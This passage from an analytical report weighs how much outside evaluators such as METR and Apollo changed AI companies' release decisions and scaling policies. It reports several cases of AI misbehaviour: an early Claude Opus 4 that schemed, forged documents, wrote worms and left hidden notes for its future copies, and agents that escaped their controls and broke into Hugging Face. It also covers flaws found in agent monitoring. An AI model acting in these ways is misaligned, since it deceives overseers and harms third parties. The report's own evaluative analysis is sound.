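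OpenAI accepted recommendations only on how to measure the danger better, by drawing out the model's abilities or adding tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 working days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. OpenAI had not asked METR whether to release the weights, so advice to wait six months would have been out of scope.

OpenAI's publication rules also led to the removal of some of the best evidence of METR's impact. METR had wanted to describe differences between the draft paper and the published one when explaining how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the draft was confidential. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change. But outsiders need to compare the company's plans before and after the advice to judge whether the advice made a difference.

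### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave much blunter advice in 2025 about an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Its reason was how often it found the model scheming and deceiving when deception would help the model reach a goal. In Apollo's tests, the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that none of these attempts would have worked in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

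Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, after retraining it. Anthropic writes in its system card that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already seen, so Apollo doesn't seem to have forced the company to hold back the early version and repair it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to that version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model for a task. While investigating this, it found it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that dealt with such instructions. It didn't think this was the whole cause, and it needed several changes to the training to solve the problem.

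An outside tester could not normally discover that a set of training data was missing, so Anthropic almost certainly made the diagnosis itself. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent, or persuaded managers who had discounted their own staff's warnings. Anthropic doesn't date either set of findings, and a company has some reason to claim that it had already noticed an embarrassing problem. Its account is still plausible, because the model obeyed harmful instructions so readily that Anthropic's own testers could hardly have missed it.

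Anthropic was also unlikely to release the version that Apollo tested, because companies test early versions to find faults while still training the model. Companies will nearly always follow advice not to deploy an unfinished model. Apollo did not answer the harder question of whether the finished model was safe enough to release.

Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believes the final model behaves about as well as other released models, based on its own tests of similar scenarios. On the Effective Altruism Forum page *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one writer called it strange to receive such a warning and then not hire Apollo again for the final tests, but thought companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

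Repeating Apollo's tests would have been useful. Anthropic attributed the scheming "largely but not entirely" to obedience, so teaching the model to refuse harmful instructions might not have eliminated it. Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial and that most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so the results may have exaggerated the danger in ordinary use. But the same tests had produced much less scheming from an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic found the increase highly concerning.

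There is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic changed the model's training, but only weak evidence that it did so because of Apollo. No public evidence suggests that Apollo changed the release date or the decision to release.

### Government testers and Claude Mythos Preview

Government institutes have found flaws that companies then fixed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The speed of the fix is good evidence that OpenAI improved this safeguard because of CAISI's report, but it doesn't show that CAISI could have persuaded OpenAI to withhold a product. When OpenAI described its outside testing in more detail two months later, it mentioned the British and American institutes only briefly and credited neither with changing a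 release.

Anthropic made a much larger change in April 2026, when it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Instead, it gave the model to a few organisations that maintain important software, to use in finding and fixing security holes. The UK's AISI also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

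The timing suggests that AISI did not cause Anthropic's decision to limit access to the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24. Anthropic's own testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company writes that it limited access because of these findings. It announced the decision on April 7, before AISI published its results.

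AISI could still have sent Anthropic its results privately before the announcement, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the institute's access to April, which would leave less than a week. By then Anthropic had probably chosen its partners and agreed terms with them. However, Anthropic writes that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for cyber and other risks, and that it used their results in its overall risk assessment. It doesn't name the groups or say when it made its decision. Outside testers may have made Anthropic firmer in that decision, but its own tests are enough to explain it.

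Anthropic also says that its scaling policy did not require it to limit access. An adviser who had improved the thresholds in that policy could therefore claim little credit for one of the most cautious release decisions by any frontier company. Advisers might have helped in other ways, such as teaching Anthropic's staff to test for these abilities, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in its account of the decision.

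Anthropic was free to exclude AISI from pre-release testing, and a few months later it reportedly did. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that the company had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from such tests. A British government spokesperson replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

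The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web points out that one missing model may reflect a single decision rather than a new policy. The episode also doesn't show whether AISI's earlier tests mattered to Anthropic. A company might drop a tester because it learns nothing from the results or because the results are inconvenient.

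### Embedded assessments

A tester who works inside a company can see how it responds to a finding. METR (2026) found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems during a three-week exercise in March, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them, one within a day.

The fix within a day comes closest to proving outside influence in any of these cases. If Anthropic would otherwise have found and fixed the flaw at some point in the next six months, with every day equally likely, the chance of it doing so that day was about 1 in 180. If a report like METR's leads to a fix within a day half the time, such a quick fix is 90 times more likely with METR's influence than without it. An investigator who began 30% confident that METR had caused the fix should end up about 97% confident.

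METR still only brought the fix for that flaw forward, by an average of three months under the same assumption. METR also thought that Anthropic's agents at the time knew too little about the monitoring to exploit such weaknesses reliably. Anthropic was already working on security improvements that the tester expected to close one of the more serious gaps. The immediate gain was therefore probably small, although it would have been larger if the flaw had survived until Anthropic was using more capable agents.

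The exercise changed safeguards, and METR did not claim that it should have led to more changes. METR thought none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose monitoring it had tested. It gave Anthropic a 26-page report and published more detailed findings in May. There is no public list of the flaws Anthropic has fixed, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with the ones that were harder to repair.

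In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and METR began its larger assessment in October. The March exercise may have made this easier by showing that an outsider could work inside the company without serious harm. But between March and September, AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their companies' controls, which gave Amodei an obvious reason to want more scrutiny regardless of METR's March visit.

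One of those incidents led to an embedded assessment at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating why the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but the attack gave it good reason to do so even without outside investigators.

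Charnock and colleagues consider both exercises valuable but limited, because each involved few people for a short time and covered a small part of the company's work. They want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and to report on its progress. Outsiders would then have a list like the gpt-oss one for every assessment. It would be tempting to use these lists to judge evaluators by the share of their recommendations that companies accept.

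### Why an adoption rate is not an impact rate

OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. That share doesn't measure METR's impact, because OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway and the recommendations differed greatly in importance.

In a hypothetical case, one adviser makes ten recommendations that would each avert one unit of harm. The company has an 80% chance of adopting each one, but would have had a 75% chance of doing the same thing without the advice. A second adviser makes four recommendations that would each avert ten units. The company has only a 25% chance of adopting each of these, but the chance would have been 5% without the advice. The first adviser averts 0.5 units in expectation (10 × 0.05 × 1) and the second averts 8 (4 × 0.2 × 10), which is 16 times as much even though its adoption rate is less than a third of the first's.

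Companies find it easiest to accept advice that takes little work. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven gpt-oss recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests, which often take more work. OpenAI also seems to have paid attention to what METR thought most important, since it fully adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations and only three of the other 11. However, several of the urgent ones also required little work, such as stating more clearly what resources an attacker would have.

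The 14-day limit excluded the recommendations that would have been hardest for OpenAI to follow, such as a long delay or a decision not to release the weights. If METR had been free to make them and OpenAI had refused, OpenAI would have adopted a smaller share of METR's recommendations, although the advice would have been no worse. Any adoption rate calculated from the permitted recommendations therefore measures how willing OpenAI was to make small changes to its tests.

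An adviser can also raise its adoption rate by asking for less. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and one whose advice is repeatedly rejected may worry about being invited back. Even an honest evaluator can learn which requests a company will grant and spend its limited time on those. This can be sensible, because a modest change is worth more than a larger one the company would reject. But if funders reward high adoption rates, they will push every adviser in this direction, including those with a real chance of securing larger changes.

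Companies are sometimes right to reject outside advice. If OpenAI had followed the advice to drop ProtocolQA, its adoption rate would have been higher, but it would have lost the only one of its four earlier biology tests on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. A funder who sees a refusal should read the company's reasons before deciding whether the adviser or the company was wrong.

Counting the recommendations is also a matter of judgement. METR had asked for graphs showing how performance improved with more attempts on both the biology and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI recorded that it had added them for both. METR found them for only one test, but still counted the recommendation as adopted. OpenAI's totals for all reviewers are also inconsistent with METR's figures, because subtracting METR's recommendations leaves five overall but six urgent ones. Some recommendations must have come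 from more than one reviewer, or OpenAI must have grouped or labelled them differently from METR.

A company could provide much better evidence with little extra work. Before a review begins, it could give the adviser a dated test plan, a list of the changes it already intends to make, and the results that would lead it to delay or cancel the release. Afterwards, the adviser could publish what changed and whether any change brought the model closer to one of those results. OpenAI came close to doing this with gpt-oss. It gave METR a draft of its methods and says it set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It only needed to let METR publish those thresholds and what had changed.

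## How scaling policies began and how they differ between companies

METR's review of gpt-oss concerned a single release, but METR also claims a much larger influence, that of having introduced the idea of a scaling policy. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes this claim in passing and counts twelve companies that have published a policy since. If those policies exist because of METR, it deserves some credit for every safeguard they have led to, and some blame if they have led governments to delay stricter rules.

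### The first policies

In 2023, METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first scaling policy on September 19 of that year. ARC Evals published its own general description of such policies a week later, according to METR's list of publications. If ARC Evals influenced Anthropic's policy, it therefore did so through private advice rather than a published template.

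Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards.

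Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model would need about six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. If a model passed the warning level just after one test, its effective computing power would grow less than fourfold before the next, so Anthropic would still have time to stop.

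OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* calls it structurally similar to ARC Evals' description, although OpenAI used its own terms and added a category for persuasion, which Anthropic's policy did not mention. Google DeepMind also had a policy by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only signatories that already had detailed policies. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had also published policies.

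### Credit for the idea and the text

When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" a broader framework "which inspired our approach". In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of both the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It also thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

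ARC Evals therefore seems to have had the idea for the general framework, while Anthropic wrote its own policy with ARC Evals' help. The Federation of American Scientists gives a similar account but relies on ARC Evals' post, so it adds little to what the two organisations say themselves. The same is true of *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a LessWrong topic page that describes such policies as ARC Evals' proposal and Anthropic's as one version of it.

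Anthropic's founders give more credit to their own staff. In a recorded conversation quoted in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Daniela Amodei says that "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared and so many others" worked on the big ideas. Dario Amodei, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan are co-founders of Anthropic, and Paul is presumably Paul Christiano.

The evidence for ARC Evals' influence is strongest for the tests of whether a model could copy itself. Anthropic developed these tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, and called ARC Evals' expertise "instrumental" to the design of its evaluation procedures. It consulted others on the rest of the policy, including biosecurity experts and the team writing a forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights.

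Anthropic does not credit any forecasting organisation, but it promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. Its own staff would make these forecasts, which were "merely meant to inform" executives and the board.

Anthropic would hardly have credited ARC Evals with originating the framework if its own staff had brought the idea to ARC Evals, even though it had a reason to be generous with credit. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, says the company would like every frontier developer to adopt a scaling policy, and rivals may be readier to copy a framework from a non-profit than from a competitor.

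### Whether the policies would exist without METR

In March 2023, six months before publishing its policy, Anthropic announced in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. These two plans cover most of what a scaling policy contains, so Anthropic would probably have published one eventually without ARC Evals' help that summer.

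This doesn't rule out an earlier influence. ARC Evals began work in mid-2022 and tested Claude before Anthropic released the model in March 2023. Its staff may well have suggested the plan, or been the independent organisation that Anthropic had in mind. Showing that ARC Evals made little difference would require evidence that Anthropic's staff had the idea before the two organisations began talking.

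The idea of testing models for dangerous capabilities also seems to be older than METR. A commenter on *Anthropic leadership conversation* recalls being on the team that came up with it in spring 2022, and credits mostly Beth Barnes and Jade Leung, who both worked at OpenAI. Barnes started what became METR that June, and the commenter believes that all three leading companies began such work that summer. Another commenter remembers Leung and a colleague proposing it in April. These are informal recollections from years later, and the first commenter wasn't sure whether the idea had come from Anthropic. If they are roughly right, Barnes took the idea from a company, developed it, and then advised companies on it from outside.

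Expected regulation could also explain the policies. In July 2023, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Anthropic acknowledged that these overlapped substantially with the measures it promised for its existing models. The British government then asked frontier developers about their "responsible capability scaling" before its summit that November, and DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection published documents in response.

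The British request probably explains why those five companies wrote something that autumn, but it explains Anthropic's policy less well. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares that policy with the British government's detailed guidance, which came out a month later, in October. Anthropic may still have anticipated the guidance. The government may also have taken the idea from ARC Evals or Anthropic, since "responsible capability scaling" is so close to their phrase. In that case, METR would have influenced the other companies indirectly.

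Dario Amodei credits Anthropic with the spread of scaling policies to its rivals, saying that "the 3 most prominent AI companies" had one within a few months of Anthropic's. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took about eight, and the British government had asked both about the subject by then. *Anthropic leadership conversation* gives Anthropic only "a little credit", which seems about right for the decision to have a policy at all. Anthropic may deserve more for the form the policies took, because its rivals could see a finished example.

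A rough calculation shows how much the estimate of METR's influence depends on whether ARC Evals was behind the March plan. Suppose Anthropic had an 80% chance of publishing a policy by the Seoul summit without ARC Evals, and that the other companies would have followed its example. Suppose also that if Anthropic had not published one, there was a 50% chance that governments would have got the companies to adopt similar policies. The probability that the policies would have existed without METR is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If ARC Evals was behind the March plan, the 80% might fall to 40%, and the result would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

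These guesses imply a 10% to 30% chance that the policies would not exist without METR, which is much lower than one might expect from METR's claim to have introduced the concept. Any role in starting the policies could still be METR's most valuable contribution, because even a 10% chance of having caused a dozen companies' policies may be worth more than the certainty of having brought forward one security repair.

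### Ties between advisers, funders and companies

ARC, Anthropic and their funders had close personal and financial ties. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky was its co-chief executive. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and he and Christiano both wrote about scaling policies on LessWrong. Citing these ties, one forum user argued that METR did not qualify as the independent evaluator Anthropic had promised, but conceded that no other organisation was better placed.

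These ties make it harder to tell what ARC Evals' advice changed, though they don't show that the advice was bad or that anyone acted improperly. If a small group had been discussing the same ideas for years, ARC Evals' framework and Anthropic's policy could both have come out of those discussions and would look alike even if neither had influenced the other. Without ARC Evals, Barnes might have promoted the same ideas from inside a company.

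Such ties also make private influence more plausible. An executive is more likely to take a call from a former colleague than from a stranger, and advice given in conversation leaves few documents. A funder therefore has reason to be cautious about concluding either that METR caused the policy or that it merely went along with what Anthropic already intended.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is now much less likely to depend on any one of its early funders. The money may make it easier for METR to criticise Anthropic today, but it does not change how independent METR's advice was in 2023.

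### What companies promise about outside help

By December 2025, the companies differed considerably in how much of a role they gave outsiders. METR quotes these provisions:

| Company | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will "solicit input from external experts" on its assessments, and commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | Will have outsiders evaluate a model "when available and feasible", if it decides that deeper testing is warranted |
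| G42 | "An annual external review of the Framework" |
| Magic | Will change its thresholds only "with input from external security and AI safety advisers" |
| Meta | Will involve outside experts "where appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind | "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" |
| Cohere | Will support customers who want to run their own tests |
| xAI | "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" in an emergency |

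The accountability provisions that METR quotes from Amazon, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA rely on each company's own staff, executives or board. Microsoft adds an internal audit.

Only Anthropic and G42 promised regular outside reviews. Anthropic's review covered whether the company had followed its procedures and excluded "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every report on time without checking whether the safeguards worked. G42's review was to assess whether the policy was adequate, which is more useful, although G42 would choose the reviewer.

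OpenAI's policy gives it the most discretion, because it can decide that a model doesn't warrant deeper outside testing or that no suitable tester is available. It has still used outside evaluators often, as with GPT-5 and gpt-oss. A company's promises are therefore a poor guide to how much advice it takes, and comparing the policies alone would underestimate how much OpenAI takes.

None of these provisions mentions forecasting organisations, although FRI or the Swift Centre could count as "external experts".

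### How the policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, so companies can see why they lost marks.

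Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best of the twelve on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
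| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its rivals. It could gain most in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. For example, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most promised hardly anything about finding dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

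The scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. They also note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Their overall figure of 54% is almost exactly the unweighted average of the four figures above it, so each area seems to count equally. If so, a company can gain as much by describing its committees well as by promising better safeguards. A reader who cares mainly about safeguards might rank the companies differently.

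The study's authors work, or worked, at SaferAI, a non-profit that proposed the risk-management framework behind the criteria. One of them, Siméon Campos, criticised scaling policies in 2023 as risk management "done wrong". His view may explain some of the low marks, since the criteria measure policies against the approach he preferred. It is less likely to explain how the companies ranked, because the study used the same criteria for all twelve.

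The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so they can't show whether it still leads. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Some other ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, cover company safety practices more broadly, so they are less suitable for judging advice on scaling policies.

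### Scores and advisers

Anthropic, which had METR's help in drafting the first scaling policy, has the highest score, and Cohere, which gives outside evaluators no clear role, has the lowest. Outside help may not explain the difference, because Anthropic had announced its March plan before any company had a scaling policy, and a company that cared enough to do that would probably have written a better policy than most without help.

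METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came too late to have raised Anthropic's score. In December 2025, Anthropic was using version 2.2 of its policy, which had taken effect months before METR published the first of those reviews in October 2025. The others followed in 2026. Only the help in 2023 and any private advice since then could have raised the score. For OpenAI, METR mostly tested models and reviewed experiments, and nobody has reported that it helped to write OpenAI's policy.

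The scoring is also partly circular. Stelling and colleagues give credit for independent oversight, so a company might score better simply because it promised to let outsiders check its work. The higher score would then reflect what the company wrote about using advisers, and wouldn't be evidence that their advice made its models safer.

### Why difference-in-differences fails here

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences when some organisations receive help and others don't. They measure both groups before and after, and compare how much each has changed:

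effect = (change in the advised company's score) − (change in the unadvised company's score)

If an advised company went from 20% to 34% and an unadvised one from 10% to 18%, the estimated effect of the advice would be 14 − 8 = 6 percentage points. The advised company's 10-point head start is correctly excluded from this estimate. The estimate is valid only if both companies would have improved by the same amount without the advice.

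Scaling policies have no useful "before" score, because no company had a policy before September 2023 and all of them would have scored zero. Comparing Anthropic with a company at the median gives (34 − 0) − (18 − 0) = 16 points, which is just the gap between them in 2025. Subtracting the earlier scores is meant to remove lasting differences between companies, but the zeros hide those differences, since Anthropic would have scored the same in the summer of 2023 as a company that had never thought about the subject.

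The companies also chose whether to take advice, and the template was public. Suppose that without METR, Anthropic would have scored 22% and the median company 8%, and that METR raised Anthropic's score by 12 points and the median company's by 10, because the median company copied the published template. Comparing their scores would still show a gap of 16 points. That figure would overstate METR's effect on Anthropic, because 14 of those points would have existed without METR, and it would miss METR's nearly equal effect on the other companies. METR made copying even easier in 2024 by publishing a comparison of the main provisions of the first three policies, just as the Seoul signatories needed to write their own.

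The Seoul commitments affected companies unequally, so their effect doesn't cancel out when one company's change in score is subtracted from another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies, so the summit can have added little to theirs, while most of the others had to start from nothing. If a researcher compared scores from just before the summit with scores from 2025, the late adopters would seem to have improved fastest, and advice would look useless or even harmful. California and the European Union have since introduced requirements that also affect the companies to different degrees.

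There are also too few companies for a statistical comparison. If only Anthropic counts as having had help with drafting, and the help had no effect, Anthropic would have a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of ranking first by luck. Its ranking first would not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even if the company that got help had been chosen at random. Counting more companies as having had help would make a clear result more likely, but OpenAI's model tests and Anthropic's drafting help are too different to group together.

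A researcher could do somewhat better by having raters score old versions of the policies, along with the documents that companies wrote for the British summit in 2023, without knowing which company wrote each one. Most of the summit documents came out within weeks of ARC Evals' description, before the companies had much time to copy it, so they are the closest available thing to policies written without METR. The scores would not separate the effect of METR's advice from that of Anthropic's own interest in safety, but they would show whether Anthropic led from the beginning.

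### Traces in the text

Individual provisions are better evidence of advisers' influence than total scores, because some point to a particular adviser. Nearly everyone concerned about AI in 2023 worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a threshold for either is weak evidence of who proposed it. Self-replication was a much less common concern, and ARC Evals specialised in testing for it. Anthropic's first policy included self-replication, OpenAI's trial framework covered related dangers under "model autonomy", and Magic later listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its four main threats.

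This suggests that METR influenced what companies tested for, probably not only at Anthropic, but the influence seems to have faded. By December 2025, METR's summary of the dangers each policy covered no longer listed self-replication for Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies instead listed AI that automates or speeds up AI research. METR also works on that risk and may agree with the change, so the removal of self-replication doesn't mean the original advice was wrong.

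On this evidence, METR very likely shaped Anthropic's first policy, especially its tests for autonomy, and probably helped give the other companies' policies a common structure. It may also have brought the policies forward by some months. If that was all it did, the direct benefit in 2023 was small, since Anthropic judged that its best model did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

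METR's idea may have had its larger effects through the law. The Federation of American Scientists considered the first scaling policies good on balance but feared that they would make regulation seem less urgent. California has since required large developers to publish a scaling policy and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a policy. If legislators would otherwise have passed nothing, METR's idea may have helped turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But legislators might instead have set their own safety standards, in which case the idea may have helped companies keep the right to write the rules themselves.

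## Field experiments on advice and audits

Nobody appears to have published a trial that assigned advice to AI companies at random. Such a trial would let researchers compare companies without worrying that those seeking advice differ from the rest. The nearest evidence comes from governments and factories. Economists have tested whether research findings change what Brazilian mayors do, tracked which ideas American cities kept after testing them, and changed how Indian factories' auditors are chosen and paid.

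### Telling mayors about research

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. The other 937 were not invited. At the session, a local instructor explained that several randomised trials had found people more likely to pay their taxes after a reminder letter. She showed the mayors a sample letter and told them how large the effects had been.

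Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached someone in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, about 32% of the officials they reached said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the whole difference to the mayors who attended. Their figures imply that an invitation raised adoption by about 3.9 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.379 gives an effect of 10.3 points for attending.

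The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect was about as large when Hjort and colleagues used only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the interviewers.

The experiment also shows how easily an adviser can claim too much credit. About 42% of the mayors who attended were sending reminders at the follow-up, assuming they would otherwise have done so at the same rate as the uninvited group. An instructor who took credit for all of those mayors would claim four times the real effect.

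The mayors may have responded to the trial results or simply to hearing about the letters, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well. The researchers also chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and politically harmless. Because reminder letters bring in money, the advice served the mayors' own interests. Advice to delay a profitable AI model does not serve a company's interests in this way.

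### How officials weigh new evidence

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then bid for the result of a study of such a programme, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, although about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs.

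Moving only part of the way can be reasonable, because a study from Jamaica is an imperfect guide to Brazil. But it can also keep a good forecast from changing a decision. In the earlier example, a company puts a risk at 4% and will buy a safeguard only above 8%. If an accurate panel reported 12% and the company moved a third of the way, its estimate would rise to 6.7% and it still wouldn't buy the safeguard.

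The officials gave larger studies more weight, but apparently not enough. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under a simple statistical model, it should have counted about 10.9 times as much relative to the officials' own beliefs, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. A company that made the same mistake would give a survey of 20 forecasters too much weight compared with a survey of 200.

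Eva Vivalt, who suggested that forecasters pool what they know about private projects, has studied the same question with Aidan Coville of the World Bank. In Vivalt and Coville (2023), *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers and other practitioners did, and were more certain of their predictions, despite saying they knew less about the programmes. Participants paid too little attention to how precise a result was, much like the Brazilian officials, and changed their minds more after good news than after bad news.

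The Brazilian officials did not clearly favour good news. They moved about 31% of the way towards disappointing results and 33% towards encouraging ones, though these figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. It is therefore uncertain whether AI executives would favour good news. If they did, the consequences could be serious, because even an unbiased panel would tend to make a company less cautious. Suppose a panel is equally likely to report a risk four points above or below the company's estimate. A company that fully accepts the reassuring report but moves only halfway towards the alarming one will lower its estimate by one point on average (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4).

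### Why cities kept some ideas and dropped others

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a message meant to change behaviour, such as a simpler letter about unpaid fines. City staff had helped to design the messages, dealt with legal and political obstacles beforehand, and received the results. The messages were also cheap, so conditions for adopting them were about as good as an adviser could hope for. Yet the cities went on to use the tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

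| Trials in which... | Share of messages adopted |
|---|---|
| the best new message did worse than the comparison | 25% |
| it did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| it did significantly better | 30% |
| the city already sent a message of this kind | 67% |
| the city had not sent one before | 12% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 38% of the messages with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but this gap was not statistically significant. With only 73 trials, the strength of the evidence could still have had a moderate effect.

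Whether the city already sent such a message mattered far more. The gap was 55 percentage points, but DellaVigna and colleagues had asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and they expected only 11. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city.

DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason was inertia. If a city already sent a letter, somebody had the job of sending it, and adopting the new version only meant changing the words. A new message had no such routine, and nobody sent it after the trial. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, the employees rated support from their leaders highly and stronger evidence among the least useful.

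The trials randomly assigned who received each message, but not which cities already sent one. Officials may have believed more strongly in letters they were already sending, which could explain part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded more of the municipalities that already sent reminders, though they acknowledge that another model could explain this result.

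They estimate that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every effective message. The cities also adopted a quarter of the messages that had done worse than the comparison, so adoption was poor evidence of improvement.

Private firms can also be slow to adopt useful ideas. DellaVigna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Atkin and colleagues (2017), who showed football manufacturers in Pakistan a more efficient way to make balls. Only 14% adopted it. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. Some of these firms might have changed without help, but the low rates show that competition doesn't guarantee that a firm will adopt a useful idea.

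### Auditors that factories do not choose

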